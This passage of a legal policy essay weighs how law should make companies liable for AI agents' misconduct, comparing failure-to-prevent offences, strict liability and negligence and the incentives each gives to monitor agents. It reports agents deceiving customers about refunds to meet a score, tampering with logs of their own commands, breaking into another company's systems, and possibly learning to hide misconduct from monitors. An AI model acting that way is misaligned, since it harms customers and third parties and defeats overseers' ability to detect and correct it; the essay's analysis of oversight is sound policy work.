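WilmerHale advises companies to keep a record of where they use AI, make a senior manager accountable for the riskier uses, and secure the right to audit what suppliers provide. In most of its other advice, the firm assumes that AI drafts a statement and a person approves it. A company whose agent sends thousands of messages by itself needs different precautions, and the incidents of 2026 suggest what they might be.

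- Limited access. The refund agent needs to read orders and request payments, but it doesn't need the power to announce that a refund has gone out. The payment system could send that message automatically after each payment. In Anthropic's and Meta's tests, the crucial mistake was an internet connection that should have been closed.
- Testing before use. The retailer could create fake customers who are owed refunds and check whether they get their money. WilmerHale recommends repeating realistic tests after any material change. That is particularly important for an agent whose training never stops, since it may be honest at launch and dishonest three months later.
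- Logs. The retailer should keep the agent's instructions, messages, payments and reasoning traces. It should also store them where the agent cannot alter them, because some of OpenAI's agents interfered with the record of their own commands. A US House bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran would require companies to preserve forensic records, including model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.
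- Live monitoring. A program could compare every promised refund with the payment records each night and alert a named employee when they differ.
- A way to stop the agent. The same House bill would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately, as reported in Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). A switch is of little use unless staff are willing to use it, as OpenAI's response to its June alarm showed.

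What is reasonable depends on cost as well as risk. Suppose that one refund message in 1,000 is false and an employee checks 100 random messages a day. The employee has to look up each payment, because a false message reads just like a true one. The chance of finding a false message is about 10% on any given day and about 95% over 30 days. Automatically comparing every message with the payment records would be cheaper and would find the problem on the first night. A large retailer would struggle to explain to a jury why it had relied on the sample.

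Developers of the most advanced models have harder choices. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, told the September hearing that Congress should require independent researchers to test models throughout development with the same access as employees. He also wanted developers to preserve agents' reasoning traces. These measures are much more expensive than a nightly comparison of two lists, but the possible harm is far greater.

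### Paper programmes, uncertain standards and small firms

To use this defence, a company has to prove that its procedures were reasonable for preventing this kind of fraud. A retailer should not succeed just by producing a training video and an AI policy in court, which is the kind of box-ticking that critics of compliance programmes complain about. TD Bank had an anti-money-laundering programme, but most of its transactions never went through it.

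The test is harder to apply when staff carry out a good procedure badly. Section 199 refers to the procedures a company "had in place", and OpenAI had a monitoring tool that raised an alarm. The company could argue that the tool worked and that its staff made an honest misjudgement. A prosecutor would reply that a reasonable procedure includes clear rules on when to stop a run. That seems the better reading, because an alarm prevents very little if nobody has to act on it.

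A more serious objection is that the standard is uncertain. Slabe writes that a lab which takes safety "sufficiently seriously" would have little to worry about, but that reassures a lab only if it knows how much is sufficient. People should be able to find out what a criminal law requires before they break it. Official expectations are still developing. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) reports that US agencies have signalled that companies should govern, monitor and explain what their agents do. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes a separate House bill that would create security standards for AI agents.

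The objection is much stronger for developers of advanced models than for the retailer, since shops compared their promises with their payments long before they used AI. According to 葉, Hobbhahn warned the Senate hearing that there was not yet a reliable way to monitor these systems. A court might conclude that if no monitoring works, the reasonable precaution is to give the agent less access or not to run it. But a jury that has just heard about a serious hack may find it too easy to say that the company should have waited. Official guidance would help, and Parliament set a precedent by requiring ministers to publish guidance on preventing fraud.

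The exemption for smaller firms looks harder to defend as agents take over more work. It spares small businesses the cost of compliance programmes, but it measures size partly by the number of employees, and AI agents reduce that number. An online retailer with 40 employees, turnover of £60 million and assets of £10 million meets only one of the three conditions, so section 199 does not apply to it. Yet its agent could deceive as many customers as a larger company's. The Bribery Act has no such exemption, so it applied to Skansen despite the company's small size. Ministers could remove the size limit from section 199 by regulation, after consulting the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities. They have no similar power to redefine "person", so making section 199 cover the refund agent's own conduct would probably take a new Act of Parliament.

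## Strict liability: paying for the harm whatever care was taken

Supporters of strict liability argue that a company that builds or runs an agent should pay for the damage the agent causes, because the company chose to take the risk and keeps the profit. They think liability should not depend on whether the agent's misconduct can be treated as the company's wrong, as it does under the identification, vicarious and failure-to-prevent models. A court would need to establish only that the agent caused the damage.

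### Reservoirs and dynamite

Strict liability is much older than software. In the 1860s a Lancashire mill owner, John Rylands, hired contractors to build a reservoir. The water broke through disused mine shafts underneath and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless and did not know about the shafts. The House of Lords still made him pay in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped.

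American courts developed a broader rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law, such an activity must be uncommon and must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Driving kills many people, but nearly everyone does it, so drivers usually pay only if they were careless. Blasting with dynamite meets both conditions. A person hit by the rubble can claim compensation even if the blaster took reasonable precautions, as Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*. The law treats the owner of a pet tiger in much the same way.

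Under negligence, unlike strict liability, the victim must identify something the defendant should have done. American courts often treat a company as careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented on average.

Product liability falls between negligence and strict liability. The victim must prove that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless. As Gabison and Xian explain, US law recognises defects in design, manufacturing and warnings, and an injured person can claim against any company in the supply chain. A bottle that explodes because of a flaw in its glass is defective however carefully the factory inspected it. Design defects are closer to negligence, because in many states the victim must show that a reasonable and safer design was available. An agent that learns to lie probably has a design problem, since other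 copies trained on the same score might also learn to lie.

It is still unclear in the US whether software is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product liability claim proceed over a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a child's suicide. The EU has largely settled the question with a new directive, which takes effect in December according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

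A company may take the same precautions under strict liability as under negligence, but make a different decision about whether to use an agent. Suppose a nightly check of refund messages costs the retailer £20,000 a year and prevents £500,000 of harm. Either rule gives it a reason to run the check. Suppose also that, even with every worthwhile precaution, the agent causes other people £300,000 of harm a year and saves the retailer £200,000 compared with employing clerks. Under negligence, the careful retailer pays for none of that harm, so it uses the agent and gains £200,000 while others lose £300,000. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm and would lose £100,000 overall, so it keeps the clerks. The economist Steven Shavell made the general argument in 1980. The argument assumes that every victim claims compensation, which is far from true of refunds.

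### Why Weil puts frontier AI with dynamite

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has made the fullest case for applying strict liability to the most advanced, or "frontier", AI. Weil observes that developers impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Negligence law deals with this poorly because nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe. A developer can take every precaution that its competitors take and still expose the public to serious danger, and courts rarely treat the decision to build or release a system as careless in itself. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne of the law firm Carter Ledyard similarly questions whether negligence is an adequate framework for agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

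In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that training and deploying frontier systems should be classed as abnormally dangerous activities, because the risk remains even when developers are careful and only a few companies do this work. Weil accepts that this would significantly extend the doctrine, but considers it consistent with the reasons behind it.

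The case for strict liability depends heavily on how dangerous frontier AI is. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the paper, Weil calls its recommendations "much more controversial" than its account of existing law, and says that most objections come from people who doubt the catastrophic risk or the politics. The hacking incidents of 2026 make the danger more believable, but they are weaker evidence against negligence law than they may seem, because negligence law can already deal with mistakes like leaving an internet connection open or failing to act on an alarm.

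The doctrine also fits the refund agent badly. Retailers, airlines and Wall Street firms are using agents, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, so using one is not uncommon. The rule covers physical harm, and the customers lost only money. Even Hugging Face might have trouble showing that stolen credentials and copied code were physical harm. England's version is narrower still, because it concerns things that escape from land. Lawmakers would have to pass a statute to make companies strictly liable for most of what agents have done so far.

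### Charging for near misses

Strict liability has little effect on a company that could never pay for the worst harm it might cause. Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. The developer would be bankrupt, and in the extreme case there would be no courts or claimants left.

Weil proposes a new use for punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. American courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. Under the proposal, courts would also award them after smaller incidents that could have been much worse, so that the developer pays for the catastrophe it risked while it still has the money.

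The charges for near misses could be enormous. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $100 million, but a developer worth $100 billion can't pay more than it has, so its own expected bill is only $1 million. If one release in 100 leads to a near miss, courts would need to charge about $10 billion for each near miss to bring the expected bill up to $100 million.

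In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil describes an agent that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them, and some fall ill. Their injuries are small enough for a court to compensate, but the agent's willingness to deceive people to reach its goal suggests that it might do far more damage with more power.

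The refund agent has the same tendency, but that would not be enough for punitive damages against the retailer. Weil would allow them only if the most cost-effective way to reduce the smaller harm also tends to reduce the catastrophic risk. The retailer's cheapest remedy is to compare messages with payments, which does not make AI models less dangerous. The developer is a better candidate for punitive damages, because training that stops rewarding deception might reduce both the smaller harm and the catastrophic risk.

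This condition is meant to address a problem that Weil acknowledges. Companies might work hard to prevent the embarrassing small incidents that lead to lawsuits but do little to prevent catastrophe, and the public would then lose the warnings those incidents provide. Weil would therefore give heavy weight to how closely the smaller harm and the larger risk are correlated.

Courts would also need estimates that nobody can yet make with confidence. A jury can value an injury, but it has no good way to choose between a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe and a 1 in 10 million chance, and that choice would change the award a hundredfold. The US Constitution also limits punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If the victims of a near miss lost $5 million, a $10 billion award would be 2,000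 times their loss. In 1993, however, the Court upheld an award of 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage, so Weil's idea has some support in the case law, though it would still be a very large step.

### What Congress has in front of it

Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, called for three changes to the law. Lawmakers already had several proposals to choose from, which differ on who would pay and how far strict liability would go.

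| Proposal | Who would pay | Is reasonable care a defence? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Law & AI, 2023 | Developers and deployers | No, for harm from agents acting on their own | Recommendations to the Senate |
| AI LEAD Act, 2025 | Mainly developers | No, if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous | Senate bill, not law |
| CLAIM Act, 2026 | Developers | No | Discussion draft |
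| ARCH Act, 2026 | Frontier developers | No, for catastrophic harm | Model bill for US states |

In a November 2023 statement to a Senate forum, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, recommended strict liability for harm that results when models copy themselves out of a developer's control, alter themselves or direct themselves towards goals (Arnold, 2023, *AI Insight Forum*). It called "the model did it" an "untenable defense". It also recommended strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. For AI harm in general, it recommended joint and several liability, which would let a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible companies and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves.

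Arnold wrote before AI systems had shown this kind of behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would fit the description quite well. The refund agent is harder to classify, because the retailer set its goal and the agent chose only the method. If "self-directed goal-seeking" includes choosing a harmful method, the proposal covers nearly all learned misconduct.

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). The bill would allow ordinary negligence claims over design and warnings, as well as a strict liability claim over systems in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition.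 Under the strict liability claim, a developer could be liable even if it took "all possible care".

If the refund case arose in the US under this bill, the developer could not simply reply that it never planned for the agent to lie, because the bill's definition of a design includes unexpected behaviours. The retailer, as the deployer, might be able to leave the case. A court must dismiss a deployer that asks to leave if the developer is a party and can pay, unless the deployer substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Choosing a score that the developer's own software offers probably doesn't count as either. The retailer would then avoid this claim even though it chose the score and kept the £10 million, but its customers could still demand their refunds under their contracts.

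The bill also requires the system to have been defective when the developer sold or distributed it, but the refund agent learned to lie afterwards. The customers' lawyers could argue that a system ready to learn deception from such an obvious score was defective from the start. That argument isn't available if no one has sold or distributed the system. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype, so the strict claim might not cover the best-known case of learned misconduct.

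Representative Lori Trahan's proposal deals more directly with agents. The Massachusetts Democrat released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. It would also make suing easier for third parties, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. That change matters to a company like Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI over the tests. The details may change, since a discussion draft invites comments before a member formally introduces a bill.

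Other proposals limit strict liability to the most serious harms. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, would apply it to frontier developers whose models cause catastrophes. LaCasse reports that Paul Ohm told the September Senate hearing that developers and deployers should be strictly liable for deaths and serious physical injuries from AI-related cyber incidents. Neither proposal would help the refund customers.

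### £100 each

Suppose instead that a statute made the retailer strictly liable for whatever its agent does. Each customer would recover £100 by showing that the agent promised a refund that was never paid. It would not matter what the head of customer operations knew, whether the complaints desk told anyone, or whether software can be dishonest. The retailer would pay £10 million across 100,000 customers.

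Strict liability changes little for the refunds, because the retailer already owed the money and contract law does not excuse a debtor for having tried hard to pay. A strict liability statute would add claims for further losses, such as a bank charge that a customer incurred while waiting. It would matter most to people who have no contract with the retailer.

Slabe's objection to damages applies here because a judgment for £100 means the same whether an agent lied to the customer or a payment system broke down. The retailer would also not have to change the agent's score. A legislature can let courts order such changes, as the AI LEAD Act would, but that remedy is separate from compensation.

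Most customers would probably never claim. If one in ten of the 100,000 did, the retailer would pay £1 million and keep £9 million. Multiplying each award by ten would correct this in theory, but English courts award punitive damages mainly when a defendant calculated that its profit would exceed the compensation, and nobody at the retailer made that calculation. Group claims are more practical. The AI LEAD Act would allow them and also let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general sue. In England, claims that automatically include every affected customer are available only in competition cases, so the refund customers would depend largely on the CMA.

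Careful and careless companies owe the same amount to a customer who has lost £100, which critics also object to, but their total bills can be very different. The retailer that never checked its agent owes £10 million, while a careful one whose agent deceived 300 people owes £30,000. The public cannot learn from a strict liability ruling that the second company behaved well.

A more serious worry is that strict liability could discourage useful deployment. A company that pays for all the harm its agent causes may receive only part of the benefit. If a medical research agent helps find a treatment, patients and other researchers gain far more than its deployer can charge them, and strict liability might keep the agent out of use even though it does more good than harm. Supporters can reply that companies pass costs on through prices, but they can't do this for benefits that nobody pays for,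 as they can for a service like refund handling. A subsidy for such work would address the problem more directly than excusing the company from paying its victims, but the legislature would have to provide one.

None of this justifies convicting a company of fraud without proof of fault. English courts presume that Parliament requires a guilty mind for serious crimes unless a statute clearly provides otherwise. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), the House of Lords quashed the conviction of a teacher whose tenants had smoked cannabis in her farmhouse without her knowledge. Lord Reid thought that a blameless person should not bear the stigma of such a conviction. Most supporters of strict liability for AI avoid this problem by asking only for money. But under Weil's proposal for punitive damages, a $10 billion award against a company that had done nothing careless would feel much like punishment,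 even if its purpose were to put a price on risk.

### The case for ordinary negligence

Defenders of a negligence standard think that a company that did everything it reasonably could should not have to pay, and that judges can work out what was reasonable as the technology changes. Ohm favours strict liability for the gravest harm, but praised the common law at the Senate hearing as "flexible and adaptable enough to apply time-tested liability principles", Roll Call reported. Dean Ball, a policy writer sceptical of expanding liability, drafted a statute to "clarify and reinforce the common law" as a way to hold AI companies accountable. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) combined this with a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules.

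In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball concedes that those who want liability to create a "race to the top" on safety "have a point", and he doubts that users and small businesses with little expertise should bear all the risk.

The Trump administration also favours existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. But the White House's policy framework urges Congress to avoid open-ended liability and to protect developers when third parties misuse their tools, The Fulcrum reported. The protection for third-party misuse would not cover learned misconduct like the refund agent's, because no third party misused that agent.

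Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas goes further and thinks it is premature to rely even on existing tort law while the norms for AI are so new. He also fears that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage small developers. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that blocking state rules could leave a regulatory vacuum. Frazier's point about new norms also poses a problem for defenders of negligence, because a court cannot easily decide what a reasonable developer would have done if developers have not yet settled it themselves. Eastland reported that there are few precedents on how careful AI companies must be.

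Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see a limited role for any kind of tort law, mostly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disputes this view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

Negligence would probably be enough to hold the retailer liable for its refund agent, because the retailer skipped an easy check. Hugging Face would have a reasonable negligence claim too, since OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm. If OpenAI had done everything a careful developer could do and its agents had still broken in, Hugging Face would have had to bear its own losses under negligence, whereas OpenAI would have had to pay for them under strict liability.

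## Which rule gives companies a reason to monitor their agents

A company has to pay to monitor an agent, and monitoring can cost it more money by turning up misconduct that nobody outside would otherwise have discovered. A company that expects to be punished for whatever it finds may decide not to monitor the agent.

### Less crime and more fines

Jennifer Arlen, an American law professor, analysed this problem for human employees in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). She and Reinier Kraakman of Harvard extended the analysis in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), where one example is a securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls. The recordings discourage some fraud, but they also help investigators prove the frauds that still happen.

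Suppose that five employees break the law if nobody monitors them, and that the authorities discover one offence in five. The firm can expect one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the authorities discover half of the offences, so the firm can expect one and a half fines. Monitoring reduces crime but leaves the firm worse off, because it pays for the monitoring and can expect more fines. Doubling the fine would double the increase in what the firm expects to pay in fines.

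The firm can't count on keeping the recordings to itself. Prosecutors can demand a company's records, and American companies have no right to withhold them because they are incriminating. Arlen and Kraakman note that in the case of Princeton Newport, an American trading firm, the government's evidence came partly from the firm's own documents and taped calls.

Arlen and Kraakman call the American version of the vicarious model "strict" because precautions are no defence. They find that it discourages monitoring but works well for prevention. They use "prevention" to mean measures that make misconduct harder or less rewarding without making it easier to discover. Examples would be changing how the refund agent is scored, or letting only the payment system announce refunds. A company liable for every wrong has good reason to take such measures, and it usually knows better than a court which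 ones would work.

They also cite evidence that some corporate crimes are more common where companies judge staff mainly on short-term profit, which is close to scoring an agent on money kept. But prevention and monitoring are harder to separate when an agent learns misconduct by itself, because the retailer may not realise that the score needs changing until someone reads the messages.

### The refund case with invented numbers

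Suppose the retailer's agent has a 10% chance of learning to deceive customers in a given year, and the deception would cost them £10 million. The expected harm is £1 million. The retailer could run a thorough monitoring programme for £0.3 million, with staff to test the agent and investigate anything odd. That would cut the chance of deception to 4% and the expected harm to £0.4 million. Spending £0.3 million to avoid £0.6 million of expected harm is worthwhile for society.

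Monitoring may not be worthwhile for the retailer. Suppose the authorities have a 20% chance of learning about a fraud if the retailer does not monitor, and a 60% chance if it does, because monitoring creates reports and alerts that employees know about. The fine is £20 million. For simplicity, the sums exclude for now the money that the agent keeps for the retailer.

| Rule | Expected cost without monitoring | Expected cost with monitoring |
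|---|---|---|
| Identification model | £0 | £0.3m |
| Vicarious model | £0.4m | £0.78m |
| Failure-to-prevent model | £0.4m | £0.3m |
| Strict liability, if every loss comes to light and the company pays for it in full | £1m | £0.7m |

Under the vicarious model, the retailer that does not monitor has a 2% chance of a fine (10% times 20%), which costs it £0.4 million on average. The retailer that monitors has a 2.4% chance (4% times 60%), so it expects to pay £0.48 million in fines, plus £0.3 million for the programme. The retailer therefore saves money by not monitoring, and a larger fine would not change this because monitoring makes a fine more likely.

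The result would change if monitoring cut the chance of the fraud to 2%. The chance of a fine would then fall to 1.2%, and a fine of more than £37.5 million would give the retailer reason to monitor. A fine discourages monitoring only if monitoring improves discovery more than it reduces misconduct. That seems quite likely for refunds, since the victims believe their money is coming and the best evidence against the retailer is in its own files.

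The failure-to-prevent model would reverse the retailer's choice if the offence covered AI agents, which section 199 probably does not. Monitoring costs the retailer £0.3 million and, if it counts as a reasonable procedure, provides a defence for any fraud that still happens. Without monitoring, the retailer expects to pay £0.4 million in fines. A careful company also no longer has to fear discovery of the fraud, because it can show the authorities what it did to prevent it.

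This works only if the retailer trusts the courts to recognise reasonable monitoring. If courts always wrongly rejected the defence, monitoring would cost £0.78 million, just as under the vicarious model. The retailer breaks even when courts wrongly reject the defence about one time in five, and above that rate it does better to skip the programme. Arlen and Kraakman accept that uncertain standards weaken this kind of rule, but they think even a poorly specified duty will lead to some monitoring, whereas the American rule may lead to none.

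Under the identification model, the retailer has nothing to gain from monitoring, because it avoids liability as long as no senior manager knows about the fraud. A manager who learned of it from a monitoring report could stop the agent and commit no offence, but would give up a profitable agent for no legal benefit. The retailer is therefore safest if it doesn't monitor, at least until the warnings become so obvious that a court could treat its ignorance as wilful blindness. Arlen and the economist and lawyer Lewis Kornhauser later modelled the same weakness. As ProMarket summarised it, limiting liability to the board or senior management can shield the company and weaken deterrence.

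### When paying for everything works

Strict liability gives the retailer the right incentive if every loss is discovered and the retailer pays for it in full. It then expects to pay £1 million without monitoring and £0.7 million with it, made up of £0.4 million to customers and £0.3 million for the programme. The retailer's costs are the same as society's, so it chooses to monitor, as society would want.

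This condition is hard to meet. If the retailer pays only for losses that the authorities discover, its expected payments are £0.2 million without monitoring and £0.24 million with it, and the monitoring programme costs another £0.3 million. Strict liability then discourages monitoring, as the vicarious model does. Strict liability should work best for harm that victims notice and can trace, such as when a delivery robot knocks someone over in the street.

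Break-ins by AI agents have met this condition surprisingly poorly. Hugging Face could not tell who had attacked it, and the break-ins by Anthropic's models came to light only because Anthropic searched its own records. A company that expected to pay for everything it found would have had a financial reason not to search. Anthropic searched anyway, so fines and damages are evidently not the only influence on a developer. It may also worry about its reputation, or about someone else finding the incidents first.

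Governments can give companies more reason to monitor by making discovery depend less on the company. In October 2026 the UK government said it would go ahead with plans to pay whistleblowers for intelligence on misconduct, according to Law360's *SFO Opens Direct Line To Speed Corporate Self-Reporting*. In the refund example, if such payments raised the chance of discovery when the retailer doesn't monitor from 20% to more than 39%, and the other numbers stayed the same, the retailer would monitor even under the vicarious model. But whistleblowers can only report what they know about, so this policy will achieve less at companies that employ fewer people alongside their agents.

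### Rewarding the company that looked

Arlen and Kraakman consider several ways to combine the two kinds of rule. One is to bar the authorities from using what a company's monitoring finds as evidence against that company. At least 18 American states had some such protection for environmental audits by the end of 1996, and some of these laws also kept the evidence from being used against the employees responsible. Arlen and Kraakman are doubtful about this approach, because officials who know about an offence cannot easily disregard what they know.

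They prefer a high penalty that is reduced, but not to zero, if the company has monitored properly and reported what it found. That company would still pay the harm divided by the chance of discovery, so its payments would match the harm it causes on average. In the refund case, if the authorities discovered the fraud, a retailer that monitored would pay about £16.7 million (£10 million divided by 60%), while one that did not would pay at least £50 million (£10 million divided by 20%). The expected total cost would be £0.7 million for the retailer that monitored and £1 million for the one that did not, exactly as under perfect strict liability, even though many frauds would stay hidden.

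The US Sentencing Guidelines for companies, introduced in 1991, roughly follow this pattern by reducing the fine for companies with good compliance programmes. Arlen and Kraakman thought the guidelines still gave too little reason to monitor and report. British prosecutors have some scope to do something similar. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO Cooperation Guidance* (2025) covers how companies should report themselves and cooperate, and those that do may be able to settle instead of standing trial.

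These combinations also address a weakness that *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) identifies in any rule based on care. Under such a rule, a company that has taken reasonable care can still profit from an activity even when the harm to other people exceeds what the company earns. This weakness is more serious for agents than for staff, because a company can copy an agent to another chain of shops, or a hundred more, far more easily than it can recruit and train clerks.

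The figures so far leave out the £10 million that the retailer keeps if nobody outside finds out about the fraud. This money gives the retailer another reason not to monitor the agent. It is worth £0.8 million on average without monitoring (an 8% chance of an undiscovered fraud) and £0.16 million with it. Even under the failure-to-prevent model, a £20 million fine is too small to make monitoring the cheaper choice. The fine would have to exceed £47 million, which section 199 allows because it sets no upper limit. Strict liability does worse, since repaying the customers only returns the retailer to where it would have been without the fraud. The retailer would have no financial reason to spend £0.3 million on prevention unless it also faced a penalty, extra damages or a loss of reputation. Compensation gives a stronger incentive where the company gains nothing from the harm, as in the attack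 on Hugging Face.

### What happened after the Bribery Act

The failure-to-prevent model looks good in these calculations. The UK has used it against bribery since 2011, but there is still less evidence about whether it works than one might hope.

A House of Lords committee reviewed the Bribery Act in 2019 and concluded, after 23 sessions of oral evidence and 61 written submissions, that the Act was exemplary, according to UK Parliament's *Bribery Act 2010 “an exemplary piece of legislation”, say Lords Committee* (2019). The committee called the failure-to-prevent offence "particularly effective" because it led people with influence over a company to make sure the company behaved ethically. Lawyers and companies who work with the Act every day are well placed to notice a change in behaviour, but they were giving opinions, and nobody had measured how many bribes the offence had prevented.

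Banks and other businesses must report to the authorities any transactions that they suspect involve the proceeds of crime. These reports led to bribery investigations only to a limited extent, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Review of the UK Bribery Act 2010* (2019). If the authorities rarely find bribery by themselves, they depend on companies to look for it and report it.

There have been few cases of failing to prevent bribery. The Home Office's *Introducing a failure to prevent fraud offence* (2024), an official assessment of the costs and benefits of the newer fraud offence, counted three prosecutions by the Serious Fraud Office for failing to prevent bribery in 13 years. The Crown Prosecution Service had also used the bribery offence, and ten companies had settled through deferred prosecution agreements, which suspend the charge. The Serious Fraud Office charged another company,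 an insurance broker, in 2025. Law360's *The Top White-Collar Crime Cases In 2026* (2026) reported that the office also agreed its first deferred prosecution agreement in several years in the first half of 2026.

The tax offence has been used even less. It came into force in 2017, and HM Revenue and Customs did not bring the first charge under it until 2025, against an accountancy firm. The fraud offence covers only conduct since September 2025. Fraud investigations often take years, so it is too early to judge that offence by its cases.

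The low numbers could mean that the bribery offence has deterred companies or that few offenders are being caught. The Home Office favoured the first explanation when it planned the fraud offence. It expected deterrence to be the main benefit and did not predict a large rise in prosecutions. With numbers this low, and most companies settling or pleading guilty, juries have rarely had to decide whether a company's procedures were good enough. The Skansen jury rejected the defence in 2018, but one verdict is too few to estimate whether courts make mistakes in more or less than one in five cases.

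The Home Office looked for official reviews of how the earlier offences had worked, but none seemed to exist. It estimated that the fraud offence would cost businesses £874 million over ten years, across up to 24,900 organisations. It did not quantify the benefits, and it could not calculate how much fraud the offence would have to prevent to justify its cost, because it had no approved estimate of what fraud costs businesses.

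About 70% of that £874 million is for training, on the assumption that every employee takes a one-hour online course. The rest pays for reading the guidance, assessing risks and telling staff and the public about the company's policy. The estimate includes nothing for checking transactions or messages. A company with more than 500 employees would spend an average of about £30,100 to set up its procedures and £3,100 a year after that. If courts accepted such procedures as reasonable, companies could have a defence without doing much monitoring.

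### Do compliance programmes reduce wrongdoing?

The evidence from academic studies is mixed. In 2002, Marie McKendall and colleagues compared the ethics programmes of large American companies with their records of workplace-safety violations and found no sign that the programmes reduced violations. But in 2011, Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that American industrial sites improved their compliance after reporting their own environmental violations under a policy that offered lower penalties for doing so. A year earlier, they had found that companies were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves when regulators were watching them closely.

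Such studies are hard to interpret. As Arlen described, a programme that uncovers more violations can make a company's record look worse even if its conduct has improved. Companies may also adopt programmes because they are already in trouble, or volunteer for self-reporting because they are already well run. The evidence fits the view that compliance programmes help when outsiders check them, but gives little support to the idea that having a programme is enough.

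### From employees to agents

Much of this evidence concerns people, and some of it applies poorly to AI agents. Training courses are the largest item in the Home Office's estimate, but they have no effect on an agent. An agent also has no career to lose. Recording phone calls works partly because brokers fear that someone will listen, and Arlen and Kraakman worry that brokers may not believe anyone will. Monitoring an agent works mainly because the company can find the misconduct and then stop or change the agent, whatever the agent "believes" about being watched.

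Agents are also much easier to record than human employees. A broker can make a call on a private phone, while the refund agent's messages and payments all pass through systems that the retailer controls. Complete logging is a realistic aim for an agent with a narrow job, though it is not guaranteed, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face found a channel their operators had not noticed. Software can then check every message for much less than paying people to do it.

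However, cheaper monitoring does not solve the incentive problem. In the refund example, monitoring raises the retailer's expected fine under the vicarious model from £0.4 million to £0.48 million, so the retailer would refuse even free monitoring. Full logs could make this worse. If they raised the chance of discovery from 60% to 90%, the expected fine would be £0.72 million, so a company might prefer not to keep them. A rule based on care can treat missing logs as a failure in itself.

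Courts may also find the monitoring of agents easier to judge. Arlen and Kraakman expect them to assess installed technology, such as a tape recorder, more reliably than human effort. For example, a court could check whether a nightly comparison of promises with payments ran. Courts would find it harder to judge whether staff responded sensibly to an alarm, as OpenAI's staff had to do in June 2026, and mistakes about that could still push them over the one-in-five limit.

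The greatest difficulty is that an agent may behave differently after its developer updates the model, and the refund agent's training never stops. A year of checking an agent's work is therefore a weaker guide to its future behavior than a year of checking an experienced clerk's. If the model changes every month, an annual audit covers one version in twelve, and a procedure that was reasonable for one version may not work well for the next. Monitoring can also backfire if the developer trains the agent to avoid setting off alarms, because the agent may learn to hide its misconduct instead of giving it up.

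But catching an agent early can prevent nearly all of the harm. Suppose the refund agent deceives 1,000 customers a day and would reach 100,000 in 100 days. A retailer that finds the deception on the first night limits the loss to £100,000. If the fine were always twice the loss, as in the earlier example, the retailer would face a fine of £0.2 million instead of £20 million. Even if the agent still had a 10% chance of learning to lie, and the authorities learned of every case, the expected fine would be only £0.02 million. Adding £0.3 million for monitoring would bring the total to £0.32 million, compared with £0.4 million without monitoring, so the vicarious model would encourage the retailer to monitor.

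Arlen and Kraakman mention this exception for employees, where detecting a fraud early stops the same person from committing more. The exception matters more for an agent that repeats its misconduct thousands of times. But it depends on penalties that shrink with the harm, and a fraud conviction does not. A retailer that feared losing its bank or its licence to offer credit after any conviction, however small the fraud, would still have a reason not to monitor its agents.

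## Finding fault in behaviour nobody foresaw or can explain

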